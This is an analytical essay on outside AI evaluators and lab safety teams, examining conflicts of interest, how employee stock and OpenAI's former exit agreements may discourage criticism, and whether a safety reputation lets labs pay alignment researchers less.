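### How evaluators could weaken the safety team

An evaluator could also become a substitute for employees who disagree with management. A manager who doesn't want to discuss an awkward concern can say the outside experts will look into it, and colleagues may feel less responsible for speaking up. OpenAI signed its agreements about six weeks after it fired the three. Apollo Research, which Balesni helped found in 2023, is now studying misalignment inside the company, as he did.

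This fits the idea that OpenAI prefers critics on fixed-term contracts, but it's weak evidence. OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators before the firings, and the three people fired were a small part of a safety staff that it puts at about 200. No lab has publicly cut its safety team because evaluators had arrived. Doing so would be a bad trade, since evaluators rely on safety staff to tell them which systems matter and where the records are. METR lost one such contact when OpenAI fired Korbak.

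Management can also use an evaluator to defend a decision it has already made. METR published its review of Anthropic's report on automated research on November 5, 113 days after the date of the models it covered, so the review could not have affected the decision to use those models. A company in that position can quote the evaluator's agreement that the risk was low and treat the criticisms as suggestions for next time. An internal team that had opposed the decision would then be worse off, because management could say that independent experts had disagreed with the team.

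METR's record doesn't fit this pattern well. A company looking only for cover would be unlikely to keep inviting an evaluator that called one of its arguments inadequate and disputed whether it had crossed a threshold. But Anthropic controlled how much evidence the public saw, and it could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. A review would help safety staff most if it started before a decision and the company had promised to publish it regardless of the findings.

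Evaluators also depend on the labs for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR refuses even donations from employees of frontier labs, so it doesn't rely on the labs for money, but only Anthropic can let it read Anthropic's internal data.

An evaluator in this position may soften a criticism to keep its access, reasoning that it will do more good over several years than with one harsh report. That can be sensible, but it gives the safety team an ally that has to stay on good terms with management. The pressure to soften criticism should be weaker when a company has publicly promised continuing access, because ending a critic's access would then be embarrassing. It should also be weaker for an evaluator that works with several labs, as METR does, unless the labs all dislike the same kind of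 criticism.

### Moving between labs and evaluators

The three researchers' careers show how closely the two sides are connected. Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Before joining OpenAI's safety staff, the three had started a position paper on monitorability with researchers from across the industry.

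METR has a similar history. It began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in 2023. Paul Christiano founded the center after leaving OpenAI, and he now sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, one of the companies METR assesses.

Evaluations improve in some ways when people move between labs and evaluators. An evaluator who has worked in a lab knows which records exist and when an answer is evasive. A lab employee who has worked for an evaluator can explain to colleagues why the evaluator needs a particular transcript, and may trust the evaluator enough to volunteer something useful. The evaluator's questions may then reach the right people much sooner, which also gives the safety team more influence.

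But the same ties make it harder for management to treat the evaluator's opinion as independent. In the example with invented numbers, the evaluator's objection was powerful because it was independent. If the evaluator and the safety team are old colleagues with the same assumptions, a manager could reasonably count their two objections as little more than one. Gyges gives the example of accounting, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as a conflict of interest.

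Job offers create a more direct conflict of interest. During METR's study of Anthropic's research, one member of the team had been discussing a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, so one conflicted member could matter a lot. An evaluator who hopes for an offer has a reason to be agreeable before receiving one, even if they later decline it.

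It would help to have a waiting period, in which evaluators agree not to discuss jobs with a company while they assess it, or for a year afterwards. But few people can do the work. METR lists about 25 technical staff, and it has six people inside Anthropic alone. If it excluded everyone with a former colleague, a close friend or a recent offer at the company, it might have nobody left to send. A waiting period could also put off researchers who see a few years at an evaluator as a route into a lab, and evaluators need those recruits. For now METR mostly relies on disclosure, so readers can discount a finding but have to guess by how much.

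## Does owning company stock make employees less willing to support scrutiny?

An evaluator who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason to go easy on it. The lab's own employees have a larger financial conflict of interest, because they usually own stock in it. A lab can threaten to take that stock away, as OpenAI did until May 2024. Even without a threat, employees may dislike anything that could lower the share price. OpenAI's threat is well documented, but the effect of the share price is harder to establish, partly because stock also gives employees the money to resign and a reason to worry about disasters.

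### How labs pay employees in stock

AI labs pay their staff partly in equity, which can be shares, units that behave like shares, or options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). Equity usually vests over several years, often four, and typically none vests until a date called the cliff, often a year after the employee joins. People who leave normally keep what has vested and lose the rest.

Vested stock in a private company is hard to sell because there is no public market and the company usually controls who can buy. Employees mostly wait for a tender offer or a stock-market listing. In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees in a tender offer that valued the company at $852 billion, according to a Chinese news report, *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (智通财经, 2026). Outside investors had bought the shares in earlier sales, which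 came to $1.5 billion in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025, when the valuation was $500 billion. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion before the August buyback. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had set no date by August, according to *IPO前再套现* (李).

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83 that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, takes the employees' holdings from the company's S-1 filing. They had about 1.8 billion options, which let them buy shares at an average of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other awards. At the offer price, the total value in billions of dollars was roughly

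1.8 × (83 − 2.91) + 1.1 × 83 ≈ 235.

*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) gives a similar estimate of $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees. Early employees with very large holdings raise that average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million, so the typical employee may have about $10 million, some of it probably unvested.

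Employees can't sell all their Anthropic stock at once. Fore reports that employees who aren't founders could sell up to 10% on the first trading day and another 35% after Anthropic announces its 2026 earnings. Pollard (2026) notes in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

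OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit papers with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Daniel Kokotajlo later wrote that the papers and his messages with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reproduces his statement. Former employees who signed could still lose their equity if they later criticised the company, as the Office of Senator Warren pointed out to Sam Altman that August.

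Kokotajlo and his wife thought hard and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the stock, which was worth nearly $2 million. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical. The company accepted his decision, and they parted ways.

Leopold Aschenbrenner faced a slightly different choice. OpenAI fired him shortly before his vesting cliff, so he had not yet earned his stock, which was worth close to $1 million. By his account, the company offered him the stock if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI chose the date to gain this leverage, but only Aschenbrenner's side of the story is public. If his account is right, OpenAI offered to pay him for his silence. Its threat to take back pay that Kokotajlo had already earned is much harder to defend.

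Few outsiders knew about these terms until the news site Vox described them in mid-May 2024. The agreements were confidential, so people who had signed could not easily explain why they were quiet. Vox also obtained documents showing that OpenAI could exclude former employees from tender offers, which would have left them almost no way to sell their stock.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may be true, but the threat could have worked without being carried out. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI sent a memo releasing former employees from the clause. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had said only that it did not intend to enforce the agreements, which is weaker than revoking them. The company later told senators that it had voided the provisions.

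The "right to warn" letter appeared less than two weeks after the memo, and five former OpenAI employees signed it by name. The timing suggests that the clause had deterred at least some criticism, although Jan Leike's resignation had also drawn attention to OpenAI that month. We can't estimate how many people the clause silenced, because those who agreed to it and said nothing left no public record.

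In July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about other parts of OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that employees had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers. If the allegations are right, OpenAI both threatened critics with the loss of their stock and removed a financial reason to report problems.

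Withdrawing the clause did not remove every threat. An employee whom a lab fires still loses whatever has not vested.

### What an adverse finding could cost

Suppose an employee holds $4 million of stock and thinks there is a 10% chance that outside evaluators will find something that cuts the share price by 20%. If the company lets the evaluators in, the employee's expected loss is

$4,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = $80,000.

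With the same invented chances, someone who holds the Anthropic average of $44 million would expect to lose $880,000.

But no single employee decides whether evaluators are let in. If signing a letter in support of evaluators raises the chance that they are let in by one percentage point, signing costs the employee with $4 million an expected $800. Under OpenAI's old terms, public criticism could have cost the same person the whole $4 million, 5,000 times as much. That threat gives an employee a far stronger reason to stay quiet than a possible fall in the share price does.

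Ordinary trading also moves employees' wealth by much larger amounts. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. An employee whose stock was worth $4 million at the offer price lost about $690,000 on paper in those few hours.

A researcher who campaigns for a tough audit may worry more about colleagues' resentment than about the share price. The same 2% expected loss on $232 billion of stock is about $4.6 billion, and the researcher is asking everyone at the company to share it.

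The managers who decide whether to admit evaluators also have the most to lose. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about $19.9 billion of stock, according to Fore, so each would expect to lose nearly $400 million in this example. Anthropic admitted evaluators anyway, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Its founders either expected a much smaller effect on the share price, expected evaluators to raise it, or cared more about something else.

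An employee's exposure also depends on the type of equity. An option is worth roughly the share price minus the fixed price the employee pays for the share. If Anthropic's shares fell by 20% from $83, an option to buy at $2.91 would lose about 21% of its value. An option to buy at $60, a hypothetical price for a recent hire, would lose about 72%. Recent hires with options could therefore lose the largest fraction of their equity's value from bad news.

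Some Anthropic employees seem to have kept more of this risk than they had to. In a sale earlier in 2026, employees sold less stock than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy. Some may have held on because they expected a better price after the listing, according to 智通财经. Employees who are holding stock in the hope of a high price have more reason to dislike an awkward report just before the listing.

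Owning stock has not stopped lab employees from supporting measures that could lower valuations. More than a thousand, including several of Anthropic's co-founders, signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition. But they gave up little by signing, and a slowdown that applied to everyone might not weaken their company's position against its rivals.

### The staff revolt of November 2023

When OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, most employees sided with management over the board. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring him back. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

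The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. The sale went ahead early the next year, after Altman's return.

Employees may have signed the letter to save the tender offer, but several other motives could also explain it. Many employees admired Altman. The board had explained very little, so even people without a strong view of him could think it had acted recklessly. Others may have feared that the company would collapse, and their work with it. Microsoft's promise of jobs also made it safer to threaten to leave, since its chief technology officer had said publicly that the jobs would match their pay.

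Some employees may have signed the letter even though they disagreed with it. Aschenbrenner, who did not sign, says there was pressure to do so. He thought the board should resign but objected to details of the letter. Mowshowitz argues that a figure like 95% support is meaningless if people signed to protect themselves. That goes too far, because there would be no such pressure unless many colleagues cared about the result.

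Because nearly everyone signed, it is also hard to isolate the effect of stock. Suppose a fifth of the staff had no vested equity. Even if everyone who refused to sign was in that group, three-quarters of the group must still have signed, although they had nothing to sell in the tender offer. But they also stood to lose the stock they expected to earn later if the company collapsed. Equity was probably one reason among several, and no public evidence shows that the letter would have failed without it.

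Anthropic's listing gives employees a formal role in any similar conflict there. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it intends to be independent and financially disinterested, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the trust's directors held back a profitable model, founders and employees with a lot of money at stake could help decide whether the trust kept its power.

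### Stock options and whistleblowing in other industries

Research on accounting fraud gives some support to the idea that stock keeps employees quiet. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) compared American companies that had misreported their finances with similar companies that had not. During the years of misreporting, the misreporting companies granted ordinary employees more stock options than the other companies did, and more than they themselves granted in surrounding years. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations.

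This fits the theory that managers use options to discourage whistleblowers, but companies in the study did not grant options at random. A company whose false accounts make it look successful may grant more options simply because it is hiring or because employees want them. Exposing a fraud is also very likely to hurt the share price, whereas an evaluator may find nothing serious.

Money can also encourage employees to report fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care fraud may be easier for employees to notice, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Still, if rewards encourage employees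 to report fraud, those who could lose money by reporting it are plausibly less willing to do so.

### How stock can favour scrutiny

An employee who has sold enough stock no longer needs the salary. At Anthropic, someone with $10 million of vested shares could have sold $1 million on the first day, enough to live on for years while criticising the company. Unvested stock discourages leaving, because employees who resign forfeit it and lose more when the share price is higher. Early employees, who have vested most of their stock, are freer to resign than recent hires. They are also more likely to be senior enough for their resignations to damage the company.

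The sale restrictions provide a rough test. If stock has been keeping Anthropic's staff quiet, resignations and public criticism should increase after the restrictions ease next spring. Some people will leave simply because they are rich, so what departing staff say will be more informative than how many leave. Jacob Coxon, however, resigned ten weeks before the listing.

Shareholders also lose money in a disaster. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that the filing warns of a catastrophic AI incident whose losses could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. If so, much of the cost would fall on the company and its shareholders.

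In the earlier example, evaluators cost the employee $80,000 in expectation. Suppose they also make less likely an incident that would cut the share price by 60%. They pay for themselves if they reduce its probability by

80,000 / (0.60 × 4,000,000) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from one evaluation. But some of the faults they find would have become public anyway, and evaluators then only bring forward a fall in the price. If that is true of half of them, the required reduction drops to about 1.7 points.

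This benefit depends on the employee still owning the stock when the incident would have happened. Someone who plans to sell in the spring would gain little from preventing an accident in the autumn, and would prefer bad news to come out after the sale. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, so even a long-term holder has no financial reason to consider most of the harm an accident would do to other people.

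The S-1 also presents safety commitments as a business risk. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the S-1 warns that the resulting dispute could damage the company's reputation and lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. Mowshowitz notes that embedded evaluators are the only part of Anthropic's plan to slow AI development that the company will adopt on its own. That is roughly what shareholders would prefer, since evaluators cost far less than falling behind a rival.

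A listed company must also keep telling investors about important risks, and false statements can lead to lawsuits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud, even if they tell only a supervisor. If a company told investors that its evaluators could see everything they asked for, an engineer who knew this was false could probably report it internally with legal protection. The act would be much less help to someone worried about a danger that the company had described honestly.

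Anthropic's rule that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company makes sense only if owning stock could bias judgements about safety, or appear to. The employees who write its risk reports presumably own stock, like nearly everyone else there, so the same reasoning supports having outsiders check their work.

Employees' donations could recreate the conflict of interest among outside evaluators. Pollard reports that Anthropic matches employees' gifts of equity with its own stock. Some of that money may go to AI safety organisations. An evaluator that accepted shares would own part of the company until it sold them, and one that relied on donations from Anthropic's staff could lose income when the share price fell. METR avoids both problems by refusing such donations, but it gives up what could become one of the largest sources of funding for outside evaluation.

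## Does safety reputation or pay decide where alignment researchers work?

Stock may discourage employees from criticising their own lab, but researchers who are still choosing between labs can accept lower pay to join one they think is careful. If enough of them do this, a lab could recover part of the cost of outside evaluation by paying less. Safety has clearly mattered to some well-known researchers who changed jobs, but pay, stock and computing power differ so much between labs that it is hard to tell from the moves alone how much it mattered.

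### What trust could be worth to a lab

A "compensating differential" is economists' term for the extra pay workers demand for a job with features they dislike, or the pay they give up for one with features they value. For example, hospitals pay nurses extra to work night shifts. Alignment researchers might accept lower pay to work at a lab with a good reputation for safety.

Suppose a trusted lab employs 200 alignment researchers who could each earn $1 million a year elsewhere, and they accept 3% less to work there. The lab saves

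200 × $1,000,000 × 0.03 = $6 million a year.

These figures are invented, but $6 million could plausibly cover a small evaluation programme. METR charges labs nothing for its risk assessments, so a lab's main costs are staff time, computing power and desks. The saving would not come close to covering the average of at least $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in its partnership with Accenture.

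Larger pay packages change the result a great deal. The table assumes the same 200 researchers.

| Annual pay per researcher | Saving at 3% | Pay cut that would cover a $10 million programme | Pay cut that would cover a $200 million programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $6 million | 5% | 100% |
| $5 million | $30 million | 1% | 20% |
| $20 million | $120 million | 0.25% | 5% |

This assumes that people give up a percentage of their pay. If they instead gave up a fixed sum, say $30,000, the saving would stay at $6 million however large pay packages became.

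A lab may also be unable to save the whole amount. Suppose half of the 200 would accept a 6% cut and the other half would accept none. The average is still 3%, but a lab that pays everyone the same salary saves nothing, because it would lose half the team if it made any cut. To get the full saving, it would have to negotiate with each person separately.

Most of a lab's reputation may also have nothing to do with evaluators. If outside evaluation accounts for a sixth of researchers' trust in the lab, it accounts for $1 million of the $6 million. And the advantage shrinks when competitors admit evaluators too. Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators on the same day, so neither can expect its promise to persuade researchers to accept much less money than the other offers. But a lab that refused evaluators while its rivals admitted them might have to pay researchers more, which gives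 each lab a reason to admit them if its rivals do.

The saving could be larger if it extends beyond safety staff. The forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers who then make the models more capable. If 1,000 of those researchers each accepted 3% less than $1 million, the lab would save another $30 million. On this view, safety staff have value to a lab beyond the work they do, and if they left publicly, the lab might have to pay more to hire everyone else.

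### Who moved, and who refused to

Jan Leike is the clearest case of an alignment researcher leaving one lab over safety and choosing another. He joined Anthropic within two weeks of his last day at OpenAI in May 2024, to lead a team doing similar work. But he had complained about a shortage of computing power as well as OpenAI's priorities, so he may have moved partly to get the resources he needed.

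John Schulman's similar move that August is weaker evidence. He said he was leaving OpenAI to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, not because it failed to support alignment research. He left Anthropic after about six months for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Tomek Korbak went the other way, from Anthropic to OpenAI.

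BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic alarmed Congress, had joined the company from OpenAI. Antonin's *Good people refuse to do bad things* (2026) says Coxon chose Anthropic mainly for its safety reputation. He worked on pretraining, so the reputation attracted someone whose job was to make models more capable, much as the forum post would predict. But he arrived in May 2026, according to 不懂经's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), and resigned four months later, two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested.

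The same article summarises *New York* magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They knew AI was dangerous when they joined, and some joined for that reason, but they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Some feared losing control of the technology, while others objected to military work or thought they could study unemployment better elsewhere. A reputation for caution can therefore attract the people who will be quickest to leave if the company disappoints them. The magazine spoke only to people who had left, so the interviews don't show how many of their colleagues were satisfied.

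The largest test of whether pay decides where researchers work came in the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new AI group. Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. Within weeks, several OpenAI researchers joined Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who became the new group's chief scientist.

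That summer, Dario Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down, some refusing to talk to Mark Zuckerberg, and that Anthropic would not match individual offers. This fits the theory that people will accept less money to work at a lab they trust. But Thinking Machines was not known mainly for safety, and the dozen or so people Meta reportedly approached there also all refused at first. One had been offered a package said to be worth more than $1 billion over several years. Meta disputed the figures. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta that October.

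People at both companies may have refused Meta's offers because they liked their colleagues, doubted Meta's models or expected their own company's stock to rise. Most of the people Meta tried to hire were not alignment researchers.

### Why the moves are hard to interpret

Stock is the most serious complication. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and its listing in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion. An employee who held $10 million of stock at the earlier price would have had, before allowing for the new shares issued since,

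$10 million × 1,500 / 61.5 ≈ $244 million.

In hindsight, turning down $100 million from Meta to keep Anthropic stock was a good investment. Nobody knew this in 2025, but a researcher who expected Anthropic to do well had a financial reason to stay, and an outsider couldn't have distinguished them from one who stayed on principle.

Alignment researchers want to study the most advanced systems, since these are most likely to show new faults, so a lab with a better model attracts them regardless of its policies. They also follow former colleagues. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and each person who moves makes it easier for others to follow. Computing power, which varies between labs and between teams within a lab, also affects the choice, as does location, since some researchers won't leave London or San Francisco.

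These problems also affect the best-known figures on retention. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers using online profiles and other data, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

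The two-point gap in retention between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is tiny. Among 150 hires it would be three people, and Anthropic was small when the people in its figure joined. Some of Google DeepMind's British staff also have contracts that delay a move to a competitor, which would raise retention whatever they thought of its safety practices. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is more impressive, but OpenAI was larger. If it had twice as many engineers and each was as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer, twice as many would still move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction.

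SignalFire counted employees or engineers in general, so alignment researchers are a small part of its data. Its figures also predate the embedded evaluators, Anthropic's listing and the firings at OpenAI. A useful update would track alignment researchers separately and compare their moves with those of other researchers who had similar stock. If Anthropic attracted both groups equally, its safety reputation would be a poor explanation for the moves.

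### How economists have isolated the effect in other jobs

A simple comparison of salaries at employers with and without a given feature can get the sign of the compensating differential wrong, because good employers also attract people who could earn more anywhere.

In a hypothetical case, researcher A has offers of $1.9 million from a trusted lab and $2 million from a less trusted one. Researcher B, who is less experienced, has only a $1 million offer from the less trusted lab. A, the only one with a choice, would take a 5% pay cut to join the trusted lab, even though that lab's average offer is 27% higher ($1.9 million versus $1.5 million).

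The economist Scott Stern dealt with this problem in a 2004 study of biologists finishing postdoctoral positions. Many had several job offers at once, so he could compare the salaries offered to the same person. Employers that let scientists take part in open science, for example by publishing, offered less. Salaries were roughly 20% lower where publication was allowed. The result held when he excluded academic jobs, but it appeared only when he compared offers to the same person, as we would expect from the example.

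To repeat this for AI labs, a researcher would collect every offer that a group of alignment researchers received in one hiring season, including the ones they refused, and estimate

log(pay offered) = *a* + *b* × *E* + *c* × *X*.

The term *a* is a separate number for each person, reflecting the pay that person can generally command. *E* is 1 if the lab admits outside evaluators and 0 if not, and *X* stands for other features, such as computing power per researcher. A value of −0.03 for *b* would mean a discount of about 3%.

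There are only a handful of frontier labs, though, so it would be hard to separate *E* from everything else that distinguishes Anthropic from Meta. It would help to compare how offers changed around September 12, 2026, at labs that promised to admit evaluators and at labs that did not. The analyst would also have to value the stock in every offer the same way, because inconsistent valuations could easily create differences larger than a 3% effect.

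Experiments avoid the problem because researchers choose at random who learns about the employer's good conduct. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran two such experiments in online labour markets, without telling the workers that they were in a study. In one, an invented company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do very small jobs for very small payments, offered up to 30 cents for a minute of interpreting an image. Only some workers read about the company's charitable giving. All of them then stated which payments they would accept. The company drew a payment at random and gave the job only to workers who had agreed to it, so those who held out for more than they really required risked losing the job without raising their pay.

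The 92 workers who had read no message about charity wanted 15.8 cents on average, while the 342 who had read one wanted 14 cents. The difference was about 11%, or 12% in Burbano's regression, and was only marginally significant. The effect was stronger among workers with perfect approval ratings from previous employers. Without the message, they demanded about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed most of that premium. This gives some support to the view that top researchers care most about a lab's conduct, but the comparison group included only about 23 workers with perfect ratings.

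Burbano's other experiment used a real start-up hiring freelancers on Elance, where jobs typically paid hundreds of dollars. Freelancers who learned about the company's social responsibility bid 44% less for the same job.

Socially responsible employers may also get more applicants. A related field experiment, *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that social responsibility increased applications by 25%, about as much as a 36% wage increase would have. It also found that responsibility and higher wages worked better together than either alone. A lab may therefore do best by offering both, in which case researchers who care about safety would not appear to accept lower pay.

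These percentages don't carry over directly to people who earn millions. Giving up two cents on a one-minute task is much easier than giving up $120,000 a year. Alignment researchers also know far more about labs than a freelancer knows about an unfamiliar start-up, so one paragraph is less likely to sway them.

A lab could still run a version of the experiment by having its recruiters send each candidate one of three true paragraphs about the company, chosen at random. One would describe the offices, another the internal safety team, and the third the outside evaluators and what they may publish. The lab would record who replied and what pay they asked for. Comparing responses to the second and third paragraphs would show whether outside evaluation influences candidates beyond giving a general impression of caution.

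Sample size is the difficulty. In Burbano's first experiment, the standard deviation of workers' demands was about 61.5% of the average demand. If researchers' demands varied as much, a standard calculation for detecting a 3% difference four times out of five gives

16 × (0.615 / 0.03)² ≈ 6,700 people in each group,

which is surely far more than the number of alignment researchers looking for jobs. Comparing several offers to the same person, as Stern did, needs many fewer people because each one serves as their own control.

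### Do researchers reward evaluation itself?

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that he would soon join METR. He wanted to help show that independent checks are possible, so that companies' incentives would change. He thought an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Among other measures, he called for companies to submit to independent assessments of whether they meet their own safety frameworks.

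Benton left Anthropic, whose stock was about to start trading, for a nonprofit, which has no stock to offer. But he left the labs altogether, and admitting evaluators helps a lab compete for talent only if people like him prefer that lab to another one. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports and testing its defences while he worked there, and this was not enough to keep him.

Other researchers, including Leike and Coxon, give broader reasons. Yoshua Bengio, who is trying to hire safety-minded researchers for his organisation, tells them that it answers to no shareholders and won't join the race. He presumably knows what appeals to them, and he doesn't mention outside evaluators. Korbak and his two colleagues did ask OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded auditors, but only after it had fired the three of them. Most of these people seem to reward general trustworthiness and to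 treat external evaluation as one sign of it.

Accepting outside scrutiny could be an especially useful sign of how a lab will treat its staff. Burbano's follow-up survey suggested that workers took the company's charity more as evidence that it would treat them fairly than as a chance to feel good about themselves. Similarly, a safety researcher might think that a lab that accepts scrutiny is more likely to keep its promises to staff, for instance about computing power. Even a researcher with no interest in audits could then prefer a lab that accepts them.

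But admitting external evaluators is a useful sign of a lab's safety only if it costs a careless lab more than a careful one. Suppose a lab that researchers trust saves $6 million a year in pay. If admitting evaluators and letting them publish their findings would cost a careful lab $3 million and a careless one $50 million, only the careful lab benefits, so researchers can tell the two apart. But if the careless lab can choose which projects the evaluators see and which employees they talk to, its loss might fall to $4 million. It would then admit evaluators too, and researchers could no longer tell the labs apart by whether they admit evaluators. For the talent market to really reward external evaluation, researchers would have to check the terms on which evaluators are admitted.

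Few people outside the field read those terms, but alignment researchers might. Many of them know someone at METR or Apollo Research and can ask whether a lab's evaluators see anything important. Recruiting pages are less informative because the company writes them. Interviews with people who have just chosen between two offers would be more informative, provided the interviewer asked what decided their choice before mentioning evaluators.

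### Should safety-minded staff leave?

A month after Coxon resigned, Bengio (2026) argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that researchers at the frontier labs who truly prioritised safety should leave. He conceded there were "real reasons" to stay, including access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he argued that the labs' safety work was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also thought the claim that competition was unavoidable had become an excuse.

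Bengio has a stake in where researchers work, because he asked people to come to organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. He may still be right, and such organisations make his request easier to accept because alignment researchers who leave a lab can continue their research there.

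The most prominent reply came at the end of October from the blogger Scott Alexander. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticises the view, which he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", that concerned employees should quit even if the race continues without them. Alexander would prefer a global pause in AI development. If governments fail to agree on one, he wants the labs that take alignment seriously to be ahead, to pause together just before superintelligence, and to spend their lead on making it safe. He argues that they would need excellent alignment teams then, and won't have them if everyone who cares has gone to a nonprofit.

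Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if one person declines an alignment job, someone equally good who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. Halberstadt also argues that employees have more influence over decisions than outsiders, and that a coordinated resignation later would have more effect than never having applied.

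Halberstadt's two claims are hard to reconcile. If a lab can easily find someone just as good, its managers have little reason to listen to the person they have or to worry when that person threatens to leave. The lab also wouldn't need a good reputation to fill its alignment jobs, so the compensating differential would be close to zero. Meta's offers suggest that the most senior researchers are hard to replace, but junior ones may be easy to replace. Halberstadt could reasonably answer that insiders have influence because of what they know rather than because they are scarce, but his argument would then depend on managers being willing to be persuaded.

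Other critics object to Alexander's plan. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that it is in practice the same as ordinary racing, because in both cases people who believe they are the good guys speed up to stay ahead of the bad guys. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. The plan does badly by that standard, since every lab can believe it is one of the good guys. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's answer that a mutual pause remains his first choice and a pause among the most careful companies his second. Alexander accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one.

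Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that the world should prepare for the failure of a global pause, but disagrees about what resignations do in the meantime. He thinks that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works", and that reasonable versions of the strategy probably help even with Alexander's backup plan.

Coxon's case gives some support to both Bengio's advice to leave and Halberstadt's advice to stay. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that previous researchers had quit with similar warnings, but that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger's agreement would have been one more former employee's opinion if he had left a year earlier, and he would have had nothing to agree with if Coxon had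 stayed. Some people leaving and some staying probably produces more pressure than either would alone, though nobody knows the best proportion, and each person has to decide without controlling what the others do.

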